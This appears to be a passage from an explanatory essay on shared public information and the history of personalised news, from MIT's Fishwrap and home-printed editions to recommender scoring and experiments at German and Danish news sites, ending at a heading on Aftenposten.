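# From personalised newspapers to personalised AI persuasion: what happens to shared public information

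## What did a newspaper give its readers in common?

Shared public information is the stock of topics, facts and arguments that many members of a public have come across and can refer to when they talk to one another. For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, printed newspapers supplied a large part of it, because every copy of an edition carried the same articles. From the 1990s, publishers began to give each reader a different selection of articles. Generative AI models, which produce new text on request, can be used to write a different article for each reader or to hold private conversations meant to change one person's mind at a time.

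The news trade has already been through one round of personalisation, and researchers measured some of what followed. Whether we can infer from this what AI persuasion will do to public debate depends on what the single edition had given its readers, which was more than one thing.

A local newspaper gave its readers a shared topic, a shared text, and the knowledge that their neighbours had seen it too. For example, a town's paper might report on Monday's front page that the council plans to close the public swimming pool, which the council says costs £400,000 a year. Even people who haven't swum for years are now thinking about the pool. A retired bookkeeper notices that the figure includes a one-off roof repair and writes to the editor. When the letter appears on Wednesday, readers know which sentence it corrects. On Thursday, a parent who would hate to sit alone in the public gallery goes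 to the council meeting, expecting company because every household on the street saw the front page and knew that the others had seen it.

A newspaper gave its readers a common topic, a common text and an awareness that other people were reading it too. These are easy to confuse because the newspaper supplied them together, but people can share one without sharing all three. Neighbours who hear about the local pool from different friends share a topic but haven't read the same text. If two strangers each receive the same private letter, they have a text in common, but neither knows that the other has read it.

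### The same topics

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think important. Coverage can make an issue seem more important without changing people's opinions about it. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea and gave it its first well-known test in a study they published in 1972. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, reasoning that undecided voters would be the most open to campaign news. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television newscasts that reached the town. They then compared the amount of prominent coverage each main issue received with the weight voters gave it. Across the five issues (foreign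 policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), the correlation was +.967, where +1 would be perfect agreement.

This high figure is based on only five issues, with the answers pooled across the whole group. It means that the voters as a group had the same priorities as the press, though individual voters may have differed a good deal. It also doesn't show whether the coverage or the voters' concern came first, because editors look for subjects their readers already care about. Ten years later, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, still described the direction of cause as disputed. In their experiments, people watched a week of newscasts with extra stories about one national problem added, and afterwards they usually rated that problem more important than they had before.

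Most later surveys found a weaker match than the Chapel Hill study did, though still a substantial one. McCombs reported in a later overview that the vast majority of comparisons showed correlations of +.50 or better. In one of them, which covered the whole of the 1960s, news magazine coverage had a correlation of +.78 with answers to Gallup's regular question about the most important problem facing the country.

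The best evidence on cause came much later, in King, Schneer and White's *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017). They persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to let them randomly choose the dates on which groups of the outlets would publish articles on an agreed subject. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 more posts about the broad policy area than they otherwise would have, equal to about 63% of an ordinary day's volume. The experiment didn't measure whether people thought the subject important. But because the dates were random, the increase can't be explained by editors following the public. The experiment also tested what happens when several outlets take up one subject together, which is the part of agenda-setting most obviously at risk when every reader has a separate page.

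### One text that anyone could check

Two neighbours can both worry about the pool when one has read that it costs £400,000 a year and the other that it pays for itself. They share a topic, but they will argue from different information until one of them shows the other the page.

The value of a common page is easiest to see in advertising, which Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues examine in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. Every reader of a printed newspaper sees the same advertisements, and the people who complain about a bad one are seldom the people it would harm. A financial adviser reports a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher reports a fashion advertisement that preys on teenagers' worries about their bodies. Neither is likely to be taken in, but they can protect people who might be because they all see the same page. Once software picks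 the advertisements for each person, the adviser may never see the ones shown to people in financial trouble. Milano and her co-authors call this loss of shared context epistemic fragmentation.

Their argument about advertisements applies fairly well to articles too. The bookkeeper in the pool story also had the right expertise and happened to see a claim addressed to everyone, and the correction then reached much the same readers as the mistake. Because print showed the false figure to many people, there was a fair chance that one of them would know it was wrong. But giving everyone the same text doesn't guarantee that it is true. If no bookkeeper reads the paper, the whole town may go on believing the £400,000 figure.

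### Knowing that others had read it

The parent's problem on Thursday night is what game theorists call a coordination problem: each person wants to take part, but only if enough others do. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) explains why a message that reaches everyone may still fail to solve it. Two colleagues are riding home on a packed bus, one by the front door and one by the back. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts to both to get off and come for a drink. Each would like to go, but cares mainly about the other's company. If the colleague at the back cannot tell whether the one at the front heard the shout, the sensible choice is to stay on the bus, even if both heard it. It is still not enough for the one at the back to see the other look up, because the one at the front may not know that anyone at the back noticed, and so may stay on.

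They would both get off the bus if they had common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Hume was perhaps the first to write explicitly about the role of mutual knowledge in coordination, in 1740. The philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell defined common knowledge in 1969.

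In many settings, people can recognise that something is common knowledge without working through an endless stack of "I know that you know". Chwe addresses the obvious objection that nobody on a bus reasons that way. He points to kivas, the round ceremonial rooms of the prehistoric American Southwest, where people sitting in a circle could see at a glance that everyone else was paying attention. A front page on a newsstand has a similar but weaker effect, because anyone who sees it there can assume that others have seen it and will assume the same in turn.

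Evidence that this awareness has effects apart from a message's content comes from San Bartolomé Quialana, a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. The political scientist Eric Arias worked there with UNESCO on an audio soap opera written to discourage violence against women. As Chwe recounted in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015), villagers who heard it on a CD at home showed no significant change in attitude, while those who heard the same recording over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting did change. Hills determined which houses the loudspeaker reached, so the two parts of the village were not chosen at random and may have differed in other ways. The soap opera also dealt with a social norm, a subject on which people have unusual reason to care what their neighbours think. The finding would probably not extend to a weather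 forecast, but it may well extend to politics, where much depends on whether others will vote, march or object.

Benedict Anderson had described the daily paper similarly, though without game theory, in *Imagined Communities*, a history of nationalism first published in 1983. He called a newspaper a "one-day best-seller" because it was stale by the next morning, so its buyers read it within the same few hours. Each read alone and in silence, but was confident that thousands or millions of strangers were doing the same, and could see people with identical copies at the barber's or on the subway. Anderson called this a mass ceremony and thought it helped people to imagine themselves as members of one nation, though he was interpreting history and did not measure the effect. Chwe reads the passage as a description of common knowledge and adds that it hardly matters what people are reading, so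 long as each knows that the others are reading it too. That is plausible for national feeling but much too strong for the quarrel over the pool, where the bookkeeper needs the specific sentence that was printed. Seeing someone with a copy also doesn't show which articles that person has read, so readers must have been much surer that others had seen the main headline than a story on page fourteen.

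### Sunstein's case for the general-interest paper

In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that free expression in a mixed society needs more than the absence of censorship. People should also come across material they would not have chosen, and most citizens should have some experiences in common. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters with a broad audience, which he calls general-interest intermediaries, supplied both. He compares them to streets and parks, which American courts require governments to keep open to speakers, partly so that passers-by will encounter views they did not seek out. He told Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* that in a newspaper's print edition you may notice a headline, read a paragraph, then the article, and "conceivably change your life".

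He gives three reasons for wanting the experiences to be shared. People enjoy some things more when others are enjoying them too, such as a presidential debate. Shared experiences also give strangers something to talk about. And people who learn of the same events at the same time can come to see one another as fellow citizens with common tasks, which is how news of a disaster sets off a relief effort. In 2001 he worried about the "Daily Me", Nicholas Negroponte's name for a news package in which the user has chosen every component in advance.

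Sunstein's two requirements usually appear together in his essay, but one can be met without the other. An editor could put a different surprise in each reader's personal page, which would fully meet the first requirement and do nothing for the second. The pool, for example, might appear on only one reader's page.

### Readers the edition did not unite

A whole country never read the same newspaper. Many cities had rival papers with open political loyalties, and readers knew it. Robinson (1974) reported that American voters in 1968 were vague about the leanings of television, radio and magazines but could say accurately which side their favourite newspaper had taken. The paper's endorsement was also correlated with how they said they voted, even after controlling for their party and their voting intentions before the election, although Robinson warned against generalising from such an abnormal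 year. Partisan readers therefore shared a text only with their own side, but anyone could buy the other side's paper and answer it line by line.

Publishers also changed pages from one district to the next, so the pool story might lead the edition in one town and be missing ten miles away, where readers couldn't tell it had been left out. Many people took no paper at all. Sunstein grants this, and that people never all read the same newspaper, but he says the new technology brings a difference of degree, if not of kind.

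In *Shaking Hands*, a reply to Sunstein, the historian of journalism Michael Schudson argues that most common experience comes from daily life rather than the press. His examples are school, weekends, Thanksgiving, illness and the fear of death. He adds that a century earlier, Democrats could isolate themselves from Republicans, and Protestants from Catholics, more easily than they could in 2001. This is a good answer to the fear that citizens with different news will stop understanding each other at all. It is weaker when a decision depends on specific facts, because people won't learn from shared schooling that the council's figure includes a roof.

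In *Whose Republic?*, Chander asks whose experiences people were sharing. He writes that the mass media mostly gave members of minorities a "Daily Them", a picture of society centred on the majority, with an occasional and usually distorted glimpse of everyone else. Sunstein had suggested that Israel's former policy of a single television channel helped democracy by giving everybody the same things to discuss. Chander wonders whether Muslim and Christian Israelis would agree. His objection applies to all three kinds of sharing. Editors who ignore a neighbourhood keep its troubles off the agenda, print nothing about them for anyone to check, and leave its residents unsure whether people elsewhere know about them. Chwe gives a harsher example of the same power. Slaveholders in the American South banned gatherings of five or more slaves without a white observer and banned teaching slaves to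 read, which he interprets as attempts to stop people from coordinating.

A fair baseline is therefore a set of overlapping groups of readers. People in each group read the same newspaper, and some groups had far more say than others over what their newspaper printed.

### Terms for what came after

Mass customisation, a term from manufacturing, means making a product to each buyer's specification at close to the cost of mass production. In editorial personalisation, a news outlet selects or arranges existing articles for each reader. Makhortykh says in *Who Controls the Algorithm?* that researchers have examined this practice less at newspapers and broadcasters than on social media. In generative adaptation, a model rewrites one source report into versions for different readers. Tailoring means fitting a persuasive message to what the sender knows or infers about its recipient. Online, tailoring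 is part of online targeting, which the UK government's *Landscape Summary Online Targeting* defines as customising products and services, including content and prices, using data about individuals and groups.

Each of these techniques removes something different that the people arguing about the pool would otherwise share. Editorial personalisation may hide the story from a reader who only opens football stories, but everyone who finds it sees the same £400,000 figure. Generative adaptation may explain the figure at length in one reader's version and omit it from another's. A campaigner who tailors messages can write to the parent about swimming lessons and to the bookkeeper about council tax, and neither will know what the other has read.

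## How did newspapers move from one edition to a different selection for each reader?

In the autumn of 1992, Pascal Chesnais and Walter Bender, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, asked eight first-year students to design a newspaper of the future. The students wanted news from home, but the Boston papers had little reason to cover places like Quapaw, Oklahoma (population 985), where one of the students, Brad Bartley, came from. Their service, Fishwrap, went online in October 1993 and gave each reader on the campus network a different selection of articles.

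### Fishwrap and the Daily Me

*The Daily Me* (Harper, 1997) explains how Fishwrap chose stories for each reader. New readers entered a home postcode and some academic and personal interests, and the software looked for matching keywords in the incoming news. More than 4,000 agency stories arrived each day, according to MIT News' *Freshman publishing experiment offers made-to-order newspapers*. Fishwrap also reordered stories based on what each person opened. Chesnais's sister was in Rwanda when the genocide began in 1994, and as he read more about the country, stories about it moved up his page. They moved down again after she left and he read fewer of them.

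Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, expected personal newspapers to use both methods. In a 1993 column archived by Elon University, Bob Metcalfe paraphrased Negroponte's "big idea" as an electronic model of each reader, which publishers could build with the reader's help or by observing behaviour electronically. Negroponte also expected advertisers to pay to reach only people who were about to buy. The Fishwrap team planned to try something similar with personal coupons, such as a dollar off a CD by the reader's favourite artist.

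Fishwrap's readers still had one page in common. After a survey found that students worried about losing touch with events outside their own interests, the team added a Page One where any of the roughly 700 users could place a story. Stories rose as more people read them and disappeared after 36 hours. On the day of the Oklahoma City bombing, that story ranked second, behind a report about the mugging of Big Bird, the *Sesame Street* character. Readers had taken over the editors' job, but they still had common topics and could see what the rest of the campus was reading.

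A companion program called PLUM went beyond selection by adding local comparisons to reports of distant disasters. For example, it drew the area of a Chinese flood over a map of Boston. This resembled, in a very limited way, the AI rewriting that publishers began to try three decades later.

### Asking readers what they wanted

Commercial websites mostly used the simpler method of asking readers what they wanted. In the late 1990s, web portals (sites where many people started when they went online) offered personal pages such as My Yahoo and My Excite. Users ticked subjects on a questionnaire, and the portal filled the page with material from news agencies and other partners. Only 5 to 10 percent of the portals' users registered for these pages, according to *The Promise of the Daily Me* (Lasica, 2001). Lasica thought the tedium of ticking boxes drove most people away. PointCast, a free program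 that showed chosen news topics as a screen saver, did better at first, with more than 2 million downloads within a year of its 1996 release. But many users tired of its advertising and the load it put on slow connections. Its owners turned down an offer of $500 million in 1997 and sold it for $7 million two years later.

Newspapers that tried the same approach also had to sort their articles into categories. At the *Christian Science Monitor*, a staff member sorted most stories by hand because the paper didn't yet trust software to do it.

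Few readers have ever made detailed choices about the news they see. Around 2018, the Swiss reporter Titus Plattner asked people at half a dozen news organisations how many users customised their news pages or apps. In GIJN's *10 Ways to Personalize Your News Platform*, he puts the share at between 2 percent and at most 20 percent. This helps explain why publishers became interested in inferring preferences from behaviour, which also works for readers who never change their settings.

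Editors disagreed about when to overrule a reader's choices. Leah Gentry, the managing editor of the portal Excite, told Harper that she would send everyone the news of a president's assassination, but she wasn't sure about a plane crash. Melinda McAdams, who had worked on the *Washington Post*'s online service, didn't want such bulletins on her page. She said she would always have more than one source of news, so a bulletin would repeat what she already knew. Her answer depends on other outlets still bringing everyone the same big stories.

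### Why publishers returned to paper

By 2008, people could assemble their own news online for free, but several publishers still tried to sell printed personal newspapers, mainly because advertisers paid more for print. *Clues in the Rubble* (Mitchell, 2010) reports that consumers spent 28 percent of their media time online and 12 percent on print, while advertisers spent 13 percent of their money online and 26 percent on print. Advertisers would pay up to 40 times as much for a print advertisement as for an online one, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in The Colorado Independent's *Print-your-own news* (2009).

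Print's advantage over the web in advertising was already shrinking. The Washington Times (2009) reported that American newspapers' print advertising revenue fell by $7.8 billion in 2008. A publisher that could match each printed advertisement to its reader might keep print's high prices while offering some of the precision of web advertising.

MediaNews Group, a Denver company with 54 daily newspapers, promoted the idea most energetically. Peter Vandevanter, its vice president of targeted products, coined the term "individuated news" for an edition put together for one reader. He told McMeekin (2008), in *MediaNews Group blazing trail toward targeted newspaper*, that he thought small targeted publications could make a profit if advertisers paid between $100 and $400 per thousand copies. At the top rate, he said, an advertisement would bring in $4 on a page that cost 5 cents to print.

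He was wrong by a factor of ten, because $400 per thousand is 40 cents a copy. One advertisement would still have paid for the printing of its page eight times over, or twice at the $100 rate. But this calculation leaves out software, delivery and the cost of selling space to local shops, and a publisher would need many readers to recover those costs.

### I-News in Denver

MediaNews's own product, I-News, moved the printing into the reader's home. Subscribers bought a special printer at a discount and paid a modest subscription. The newspaper reimbursed them for ink and paper, and advertisers paid the newspaper. In Nieman Lab's *Back to the future* (2009), the MediaNews executive Mark Winkler says printing and delivery were the company's greatest expense. He hoped to print and deliver only on the three days a week that brought in 65 to 70 percent of revenue. According to the same article,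 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* had begun transmitting an edition by radio to facsimile machines in people's homes in 1939, though the idea never went much further.

I-News readers could choose up to twenty of the Associated Press's 240 news categories, plus one city and one public figure, according to Garber's *My Buddy Personalized Newsletter and Me…* (2009). They received twelve pages of news and two of coupons. Vandevanter's *I-News to test in Denver, then roll out in L.A* (2009), published in News & Tech, explains that the software for the Denver version first laid out articles from the late edition of the *Denver Post*, in the same order of importance as in the printed paper, and then added the agency stories the reader had chosen. Every subscriber would therefore see the *Post*'s lead story, whatever categories they had picked.

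The test was very small. MediaPost's *MediaNews To Test Home-Printed News* describes a plan to start with 25 households and 60 hotel guests in Denver in June 2009, then add 300 homes in Los Angeles in August. Even at Vandevanter's top rate, an advertisement shown to all 85 Denver readers would have earned $34 an issue.

Vandevanter was confident about the business model but admitted not knowing whether people wanted the product. In July, The Colorado Independent wrote that there was still no word on how the experiment had gone. It is unclear when I-News ended or whether the Los Angeles launch took place. I-News most likely failed to spread because, as MediaPost suggested at the time, people had little reason to buy a single-purpose printer for news they could read free online.

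I-News did win a ruling that could have helped its successors. In October 2009, the Audit Bureau of Circulations, which verified newspapers' sales figures for advertisers, wrote that it would count I-News as a "Unique Edition of the Denver Post". Vandevanter published the sentence on his Individuated News blog. Without the ruling, each subscriber who switched to I-News would have reduced the *Post*'s official circulation, which publishers use to set advertising prices. The ruling also made circulation a weaker measure of how many people read the same material, because a newspaper's total could now include copies that differed in most of their contents.

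### The Washington Times and niiu

The *Washington Times* tried a personalised edition that needed no new equipment in the home. Its National Weekly Edition already went out by post, so delivery carriers did not have to match each copy to the right door. Subscribers used a website to choose the kinds of articles they wanted, and could change their choices until noon on Thursday. That night, according to Printing Impressions' *Océ Helps Make Personalized Washington Times Edition a Success*, the newspaper sent the finished articles and the subscribers' choices to Syntops, a German software company, which assembled a separate file for each person. A digital press then printed 60 different newspapers, averaging about 48 pages, in two minutes and 14 seconds. The newspaper posted them on Friday with the ordinary edition.

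On his personal newspaper blog, Vandevanter, who called it the first individuated weekly for paying subscribers, put the number of readers at about 120. A press release by Océ, which made the printing press, gave the number as 60. The two figures may refer to different stages of the trial. Of the 60 readers, 44 answered a survey, and 70 percent of those said they would be likely to subscribe to an individuated publication. The readers had volunteered to try a novelty, so the result is weak evidence about the newspaper's other subscribers.

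Printing was evidently no longer the obstacle. But by December 2009, John Solomon, the executive editor who had promoted the experiment, had resigned, and The Washington Times had announced that it would lay off at least 40 percent of its staff. The paper continued to offer its ordinary national weekly. The layoffs probably ended the individuated version, although it is unclear exactly when it stopped.

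niiu, a daily launched in Berlin on 16 November 2009, came closest to being a normal newspaper business. Its founders, Wanja Oberhof and Hendrik Tiedemann, paid established newspapers for the right to reprint their pages, and delivered the result before eight in the morning. Students paid €1.20 a copy and everyone else €1.80. More than 1,000 people had signed up by the launch, and the founders hoped to print 5,000 copies a day within six months, as reported in AFP's *Europe's first 'personalised paper' rolls off the presses* (2009).

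Readers built their copies out of whole pages. PrintWeek's *Niiu is a great leap forward in the drive towards personalised newspapers* gives the example of someone who takes a national newspaper's front page, local pages from Berlin, one page from the town where their family lives and the sports section of a tabloid. That person saw the same front page as the national newspaper's own readers, so a good deal of text was still shared. But another subscriber could leave out every front page. If someone chose too few pages to fill the 24 available, niiu added front pages from other newspapers, so the readers who chose the fewest pages may have received the most general news.

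niiu's founders had promised to let advertisers target people by what they chose to read, but PrintWeek found that niiu reprinted the advertisements already on the original pages. This left niiu heavily dependent on the cover price. Even 5,000 copies at the full €1.80 would have brought in only €9,000 a day to pay for licences, printing and early-morning delivery. According to Janischewski's *Relaunch for niiu as iPad app* (2012), niiu stopped printing in January 2011 because it had too few subscribers. GXpress' *Post mortem, the 'individualised' newspaper spawns an app* (2013) adds that the print production had been "error prone". The founders brought niiu back as an iPad app.

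Stand-alone digital services also struggled to attract readers. Poynter reported that Ongo, a paid product from several large newspaper publishers, closed after failing to find an audience. The *Washington Post*'s Trove, launched in 2011 as a personalised news service, became more useful as the technology behind other products, including a personal section of the newspaper's website. Publishers were starting to personalise pages that people already visited instead of selling personalisation as a separate product.

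### How a news recommender ranks articles

On a website, software can choose from everything the newsroom has published. Plattner writes that larger news organisations publish about 1,000 stories a day and that the average online reader opens five. A news recommender tries to predict which stories a particular reader will want and puts them near the top.

Personalised selection starts with the reader's history. Suppose the bookkeeper from the swimming-pool dispute has opened 40 articles this month, including 24 about local politics, four about football and six about food. A football fan in the same town has also opened 40, including one about local politics, 34 about football and four about food.

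The software could use these shares directly as its estimate of interest. That works badly for a new reader, because someone who has opened a single article about football would appear to care about nothing else. Many systems therefore mix a reader's own record with the average for all readers. A simple way is to give everyone ten imaginary clicks, divided among the categories as the average reader's clicks are:

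**Interest = (reader's clicks in the category + 10 × average share) ÷ (reader's total clicks + 10)**

If local politics receives 20 percent of all clicks on the site, the bookkeeper's interest in it is (24 + 2) ÷ 50, or 0.52, and the football fan's is (1 + 2) ÷ 50, or 0.06. The other figures in the table below assume that football receives 40 percent of all clicks and food 10 percent.

The recommender also needs a measure of each article's popularity and freshness. Popularity here means an article's clicks in the past hour divided by those of the site's most-clicked article. For freshness, an editor can give each story a lifetime. Editors at a Danish regional publisher proposed this after their software recommended outdated articles (Gartry, 2024, *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news*). A report about a traffic accident, for example, would expire when the road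 cleared. Freshness here is the fraction of the lifetime that remains. The pool story is one day into a five-day life, so it scores 0.8. The story on last night's international football match is halfway through a one-day life and scores 0.5, and a restaurant review one day into a ten-day life scores 0.9.

A basic score combines the three quantities:

**Score = freshness × (0.7 × interest + 0.3 × popularity)**

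| Article | Popularity | Freshness | Bookkeeper's interest | Football fan's interest | Bookkeeper's score | Football fan's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pool closure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| International match | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Restaurant review | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

For the bookkeeper and the pool article, the calculation is 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.41. The bookkeeper's page shows the articles in the order pool, match, restaurant, while the football fan's page shows match, restaurant, pool. If the page has room for only two articles, the fan doesn't learn that the pool may close.

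Interest is the only quantity in the formula that differs between the two readers. If the publisher gives all the weight to popularity, both readers see the match first, the pool second and the restaurant third. The weight on interest therefore determines how much the page varies from reader to reader.

Editors can change the result by adding a bonus of 0.2 to the pool story, which would raise its score for the football fan to 0.35 and put it in second place. They could also reserve the top position for it on every page. Readers who know about that policy can assume that their neighbours saw the story too, which they couldn't assume with a bonus. A quota for local news is a less dependable way to get the story onto the page. The Danish publisher set minimum shares of local news, for example 50 percent of a reader's recommendations. The restaurant review would already fill such a quota for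 the football fan, so the pool story would stay off the page.

The system adds each new click to the reader's history. The football fan can't click on a story that the page never shows, so a history with few clicks on local politics partly reflects earlier rankings. Real recommenders use more signals than this example and usually learn each signal's weight from data. Plattner's list of possible signals includes reading time, location, favourite authors, preferred article length and a reader's tolerance for old news.

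### How far newspapers went

Few newspapers let software choose everything on the page. Gartry, who interviewed people at publishers in five countries, found that no two companies personalised in the same way, but most kept people involved in the selection. Her examples describe practice up to June 2024. Sky News in Britain did not personalise its homepage. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation was preparing "For You" feeds while leaving its homepage to editors.

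Algorithms filled almost the entire homepage of Canada's *Globe and Mail*, but editors always chose the top three stories. Sonali Verma, who led the work for the newsroom, said the paper wanted all of Canada to know what those stories were, whether or not people liked them. An automated page isn't necessarily personalised, though. The *Globe*'s scoring system ranked articles by measures such as how many subscriptions they sold and how often people shared them, and a page ranked only by those measures would look the same to everyone.

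Sweden's public radio broadcaster, Sveriges Radio, built editorial judgement into the score. Its system used each story's general news value, its expected lifespan and public-service values, such as whether the reporter had gone to the scene and whether the story included people affected by the events. Some of its digital editors found this restrictive and worked around it by pinning stories or changing their publication times. The Danish publisher's editors added rules for timeliness and local news and kept control of the top stories, but the company later abandoned the project except for a newsletter. Jannie Møller Hartley, one of the researchers who had studied the project, blamed poor integration, departments that worked in isolation and unresolved editorial concerns.

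Some publishers also began to present the same article in different ways. By about 2018, the *Washington Post* had a tool called Bandito that tested different headlines, pictures and summaries and showed the more successful combinations to more readers. It did this separately for groups such as readers in India and readers in Canada. Two people could therefore see different headlines for the same report, and if they read only the headline, they would have read different texts.

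The media consultant Vin Crosbie has argued for going much further. In a passage quoted by Ferrier (2008), he wrote that each person has an individual mix of common, group and specific interests, and can satisfy them online better than an editor can by guessing. He now says in *Ad Interim*, an issue of his newsletter, that individuated media, in which he includes the feeds of companies such as Google and Facebook, have already replaced mass media as people's main source of news and entertainment. His claim is more persuasive for those feeds than for newspapers, many of which he is still trying to convince.

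In *How Small Mass Media Companies Now Can Individuate Their Contents* (2026), Crosbie explains that a local daily could start by buying a desktop AI computer for about $4,700, loading its archive and incoming stories onto it, and sending newsletters based on where readers live and what they ask for. It could then personalise its homepage. He advises editors not to let AI write original stories yet, but would let it rewrite existing ones for different readers. He accepts that some people will end up in information bubbles, but thinks the benefit of giving others more relevant news justifies this.

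Crosbie responds to the loss of shared news by saying that editors can choose any degree of individuation. If someone sold the town to Albania, he writes, the editor could make sure that everybody heard about it. The choice is harder for a story like the swimming pool, because a local newspaper has several stories of that size every week, and an editor who sends them all to everyone has mostly returned to a single edition.

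## What happened when newspapers tested personalised pages?

When a newspaper personalises its website, its readers as a group may read a wider range of stories while any two of them read fewer of the same stories. A publisher can therefore report that personalisation increased diversity without knowing how it affected shared public information.

Suppose three people each read three stories. If they all see the same page, they might all read stories 1, 2 and 3. If each sees a personalised page, one might read stories 1, 4 and 5, another 1, 6 and 7, and the third 1, 8 and 9. With personalised pages, the group reads seven different stories instead of three, although each person still reads three. Any two people share only one of the five stories they read between them, instead of all three.

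### Measuring variety

Catalogue coverage is the share of available stories that at least one reader opens. Overlap is how much of their reading two readers have in common. In the example, coverage rises and overlap falls.

Individual diversity is the range of topics that one reader reads about. Suppose stories 1, 2, 4 and 5 cover politics, stories 3, 6 and 7 cover sport, and stories 8 and 9 cover food. On the common page, everyone reads two stories about politics and one about sport. On the personalised pages, one person reads only about politics, and the others each read one story about politics and two about a favourite subject.

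Researchers often measure how concentrated a person's reading is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use for market shares. They square each topic's share of the person's clicks and add up the squares. Someone who reads only one topic scores 1, and lower scores mean more variety. For a whole group, researchers often use the Gini index, which is 0 when every topic receives the same number of clicks and rises as clicks become concentrated on a few topics.

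| Measure | Same page for everyone | Personalised pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catalogue coverage, with nine stories available | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Concentration of the average reader's clicks (Herfindahl–Hirschman) | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Inequality of the group's clicks across topics (Gini) | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Overlap between any two readers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

The average reader's choices have become narrower while the group's have become more even, because people with different tastes have moved in different directions. Researchers would conclude that personalisation had made reading more diverse if they measured only the group, and less diverse if they measured only individuals. In both cases they would miss the fall in overlap between readers' choices.

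Even when a news website shows everyone the same page, people are far from all reading the same articles. Vrijenhoek notes that the BBC publishes around 200 items a day, which would take more than three hours to read at one minute each. Readers have to skip nearly all of them, and they don't all choose the same ones to read.

### One personalised slot in Germany

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes an experiment at a German news website with more than 20 million visitors a month. The experiment began in December 2017 and lasted more than 20 weeks. Each time someone opened the homepage, the site randomly showed either the editor's page or a version in which software chose the article in the fourth slot. The top three articles were the same in both versions.

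The software chose from about 80 articles that editors had put on the homepage, and typically moved its choice up by ten places. Its method, developed by Google engineers for Google News, combined a reader's own clicks with those of all readers, much like the score worked out earlier for the bookkeeper and the football fan.

Readers clicked on the fourth slot about 4% more often when the software had filled it, based on comparing each reader's personalised visits with their other visits. Comparing all visits without matching them by reader showed a fall of 1.1%, probably because the site had many occasional visitors the software knew little about. The editor's choice drew more clicks from people with three previous visits or fewer. Among people with about 50 previous visits, the software's choice drew 18.5% more clicks, and this gain grew little with further visits.

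The software's choices quickly got worse without new data on what people had read. When a coding error cut off that data for six days in January 2018, clicks on its choices fell to 11% below those on the editor's. The editor also did better when interest in a subject suddenly jumped, such as when German athletes won gold medals at the Winter Olympics. Many people want the same story on such days, and an experienced editor can recognise it before there are many clicks for the software to learn from. According to *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, more experienced editors did better against the software than less experienced ones.

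Personalisation also made individual readers' clicks more concentrated, raising the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for the fourth slot by 6%. The effect was small at first but grew as people returned and the software relied more on their own histories. It was larger among people who had already read narrowly before the experiment.

The fourth slot received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so a reader could become noticeably narrower there without their overall reading changing much. Claussen and colleagues also randomised visits rather than people, so nobody spent 20 weeks with only the personalised page. This makes the experiment a weak test of what years of personalisation might do. The researchers didn't measure how much readers' articles overlapped, but the overlap probably didn't fall by much because everyone still saw the same top three articles.

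The finding about diversity is also less well established than the finding about clicks. It comes from the working paper. The journal version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), appeared in *Management Science* under the same main title, but its abstract doesn't mention diversity. The abstract reports the results about clicks and estimates that the best combination of editors and software would increase them by up to 13%. The journal version also leaves out most of the working paper's references on filter bubbles, in which software mostly shows people what matches their past choices. These changes suggest, though they don't prove, that the authors dropped the diversity analysis before publication. They registered the trial, as *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (2019), after it ended, so the registration can't show that they planned the analysis before they had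 the data.

The commercial gain was modest. Claussen and colleagues estimated that personalising the whole homepage would bring in another $18,270 a month, while a data scientist to run it would cost about $7,200. They assumed every slot would gain as much as the fourth one did, which is optimistic because a click on one article can replace a click on another. When Google tested the same method on Google News, clicks on recommended stories rose by 30%, but total clicks on the site did not increase.

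### A Danish tabloid during an election

In *Algorithmic agenda-setting*, Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg (2024) tested a news recommender on a Danish tabloid's website during a much more politically sensitive period, Denmark's 2022 general election. A treatment group of 63,721 readers saw personalised recommendations and a control group of 16,051 did not. They compared how much political news the two groups saw, which politicians and issues it featured, and how varied the overall mix was.

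Personalisation gave people softer news, which generally means more entertainment and human interest and less about public affairs. It also reduced the variety of topics, politicians and issues they saw. These effects were statistically significant but small. With almost 80,000 people, the experiment could detect differences that no individual reader would notice.

Part of the effect came directly from the software moving stories up or down the page, and the rest came from changes in how people used the site. For example, someone who finds a celebrity story at the top may open it, follow a link to another and never scroll down to the election coverage, so the software's choice for the first page also affects what they read on later ones.

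Einarsson and colleagues argue that small effects could still matter if the software systematically gave certain types of politicians more exposure, and that such effects are hard to discover. Rival parties can see and challenge a bias on a printed front page, but only someone who could examine the publisher's records would see a slight preference spread over 60,000 different pages.

The experiment shows that personalisation changed exposure, which is only the first step in agenda-setting. Researchers would have to survey both groups to find out whether readers' ideas about the most important issues had also changed. Recommenders do not always favour lighter news. At the German site, which concentrated on politics, finance and sport, personalisation increased the share of clicks in the fourth slot that went to political stories. A recommender that learns from its audience will probably shift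 the mix of news in different directions at a tabloid and a political website.

### A fifth of the score at *Aftenposten*

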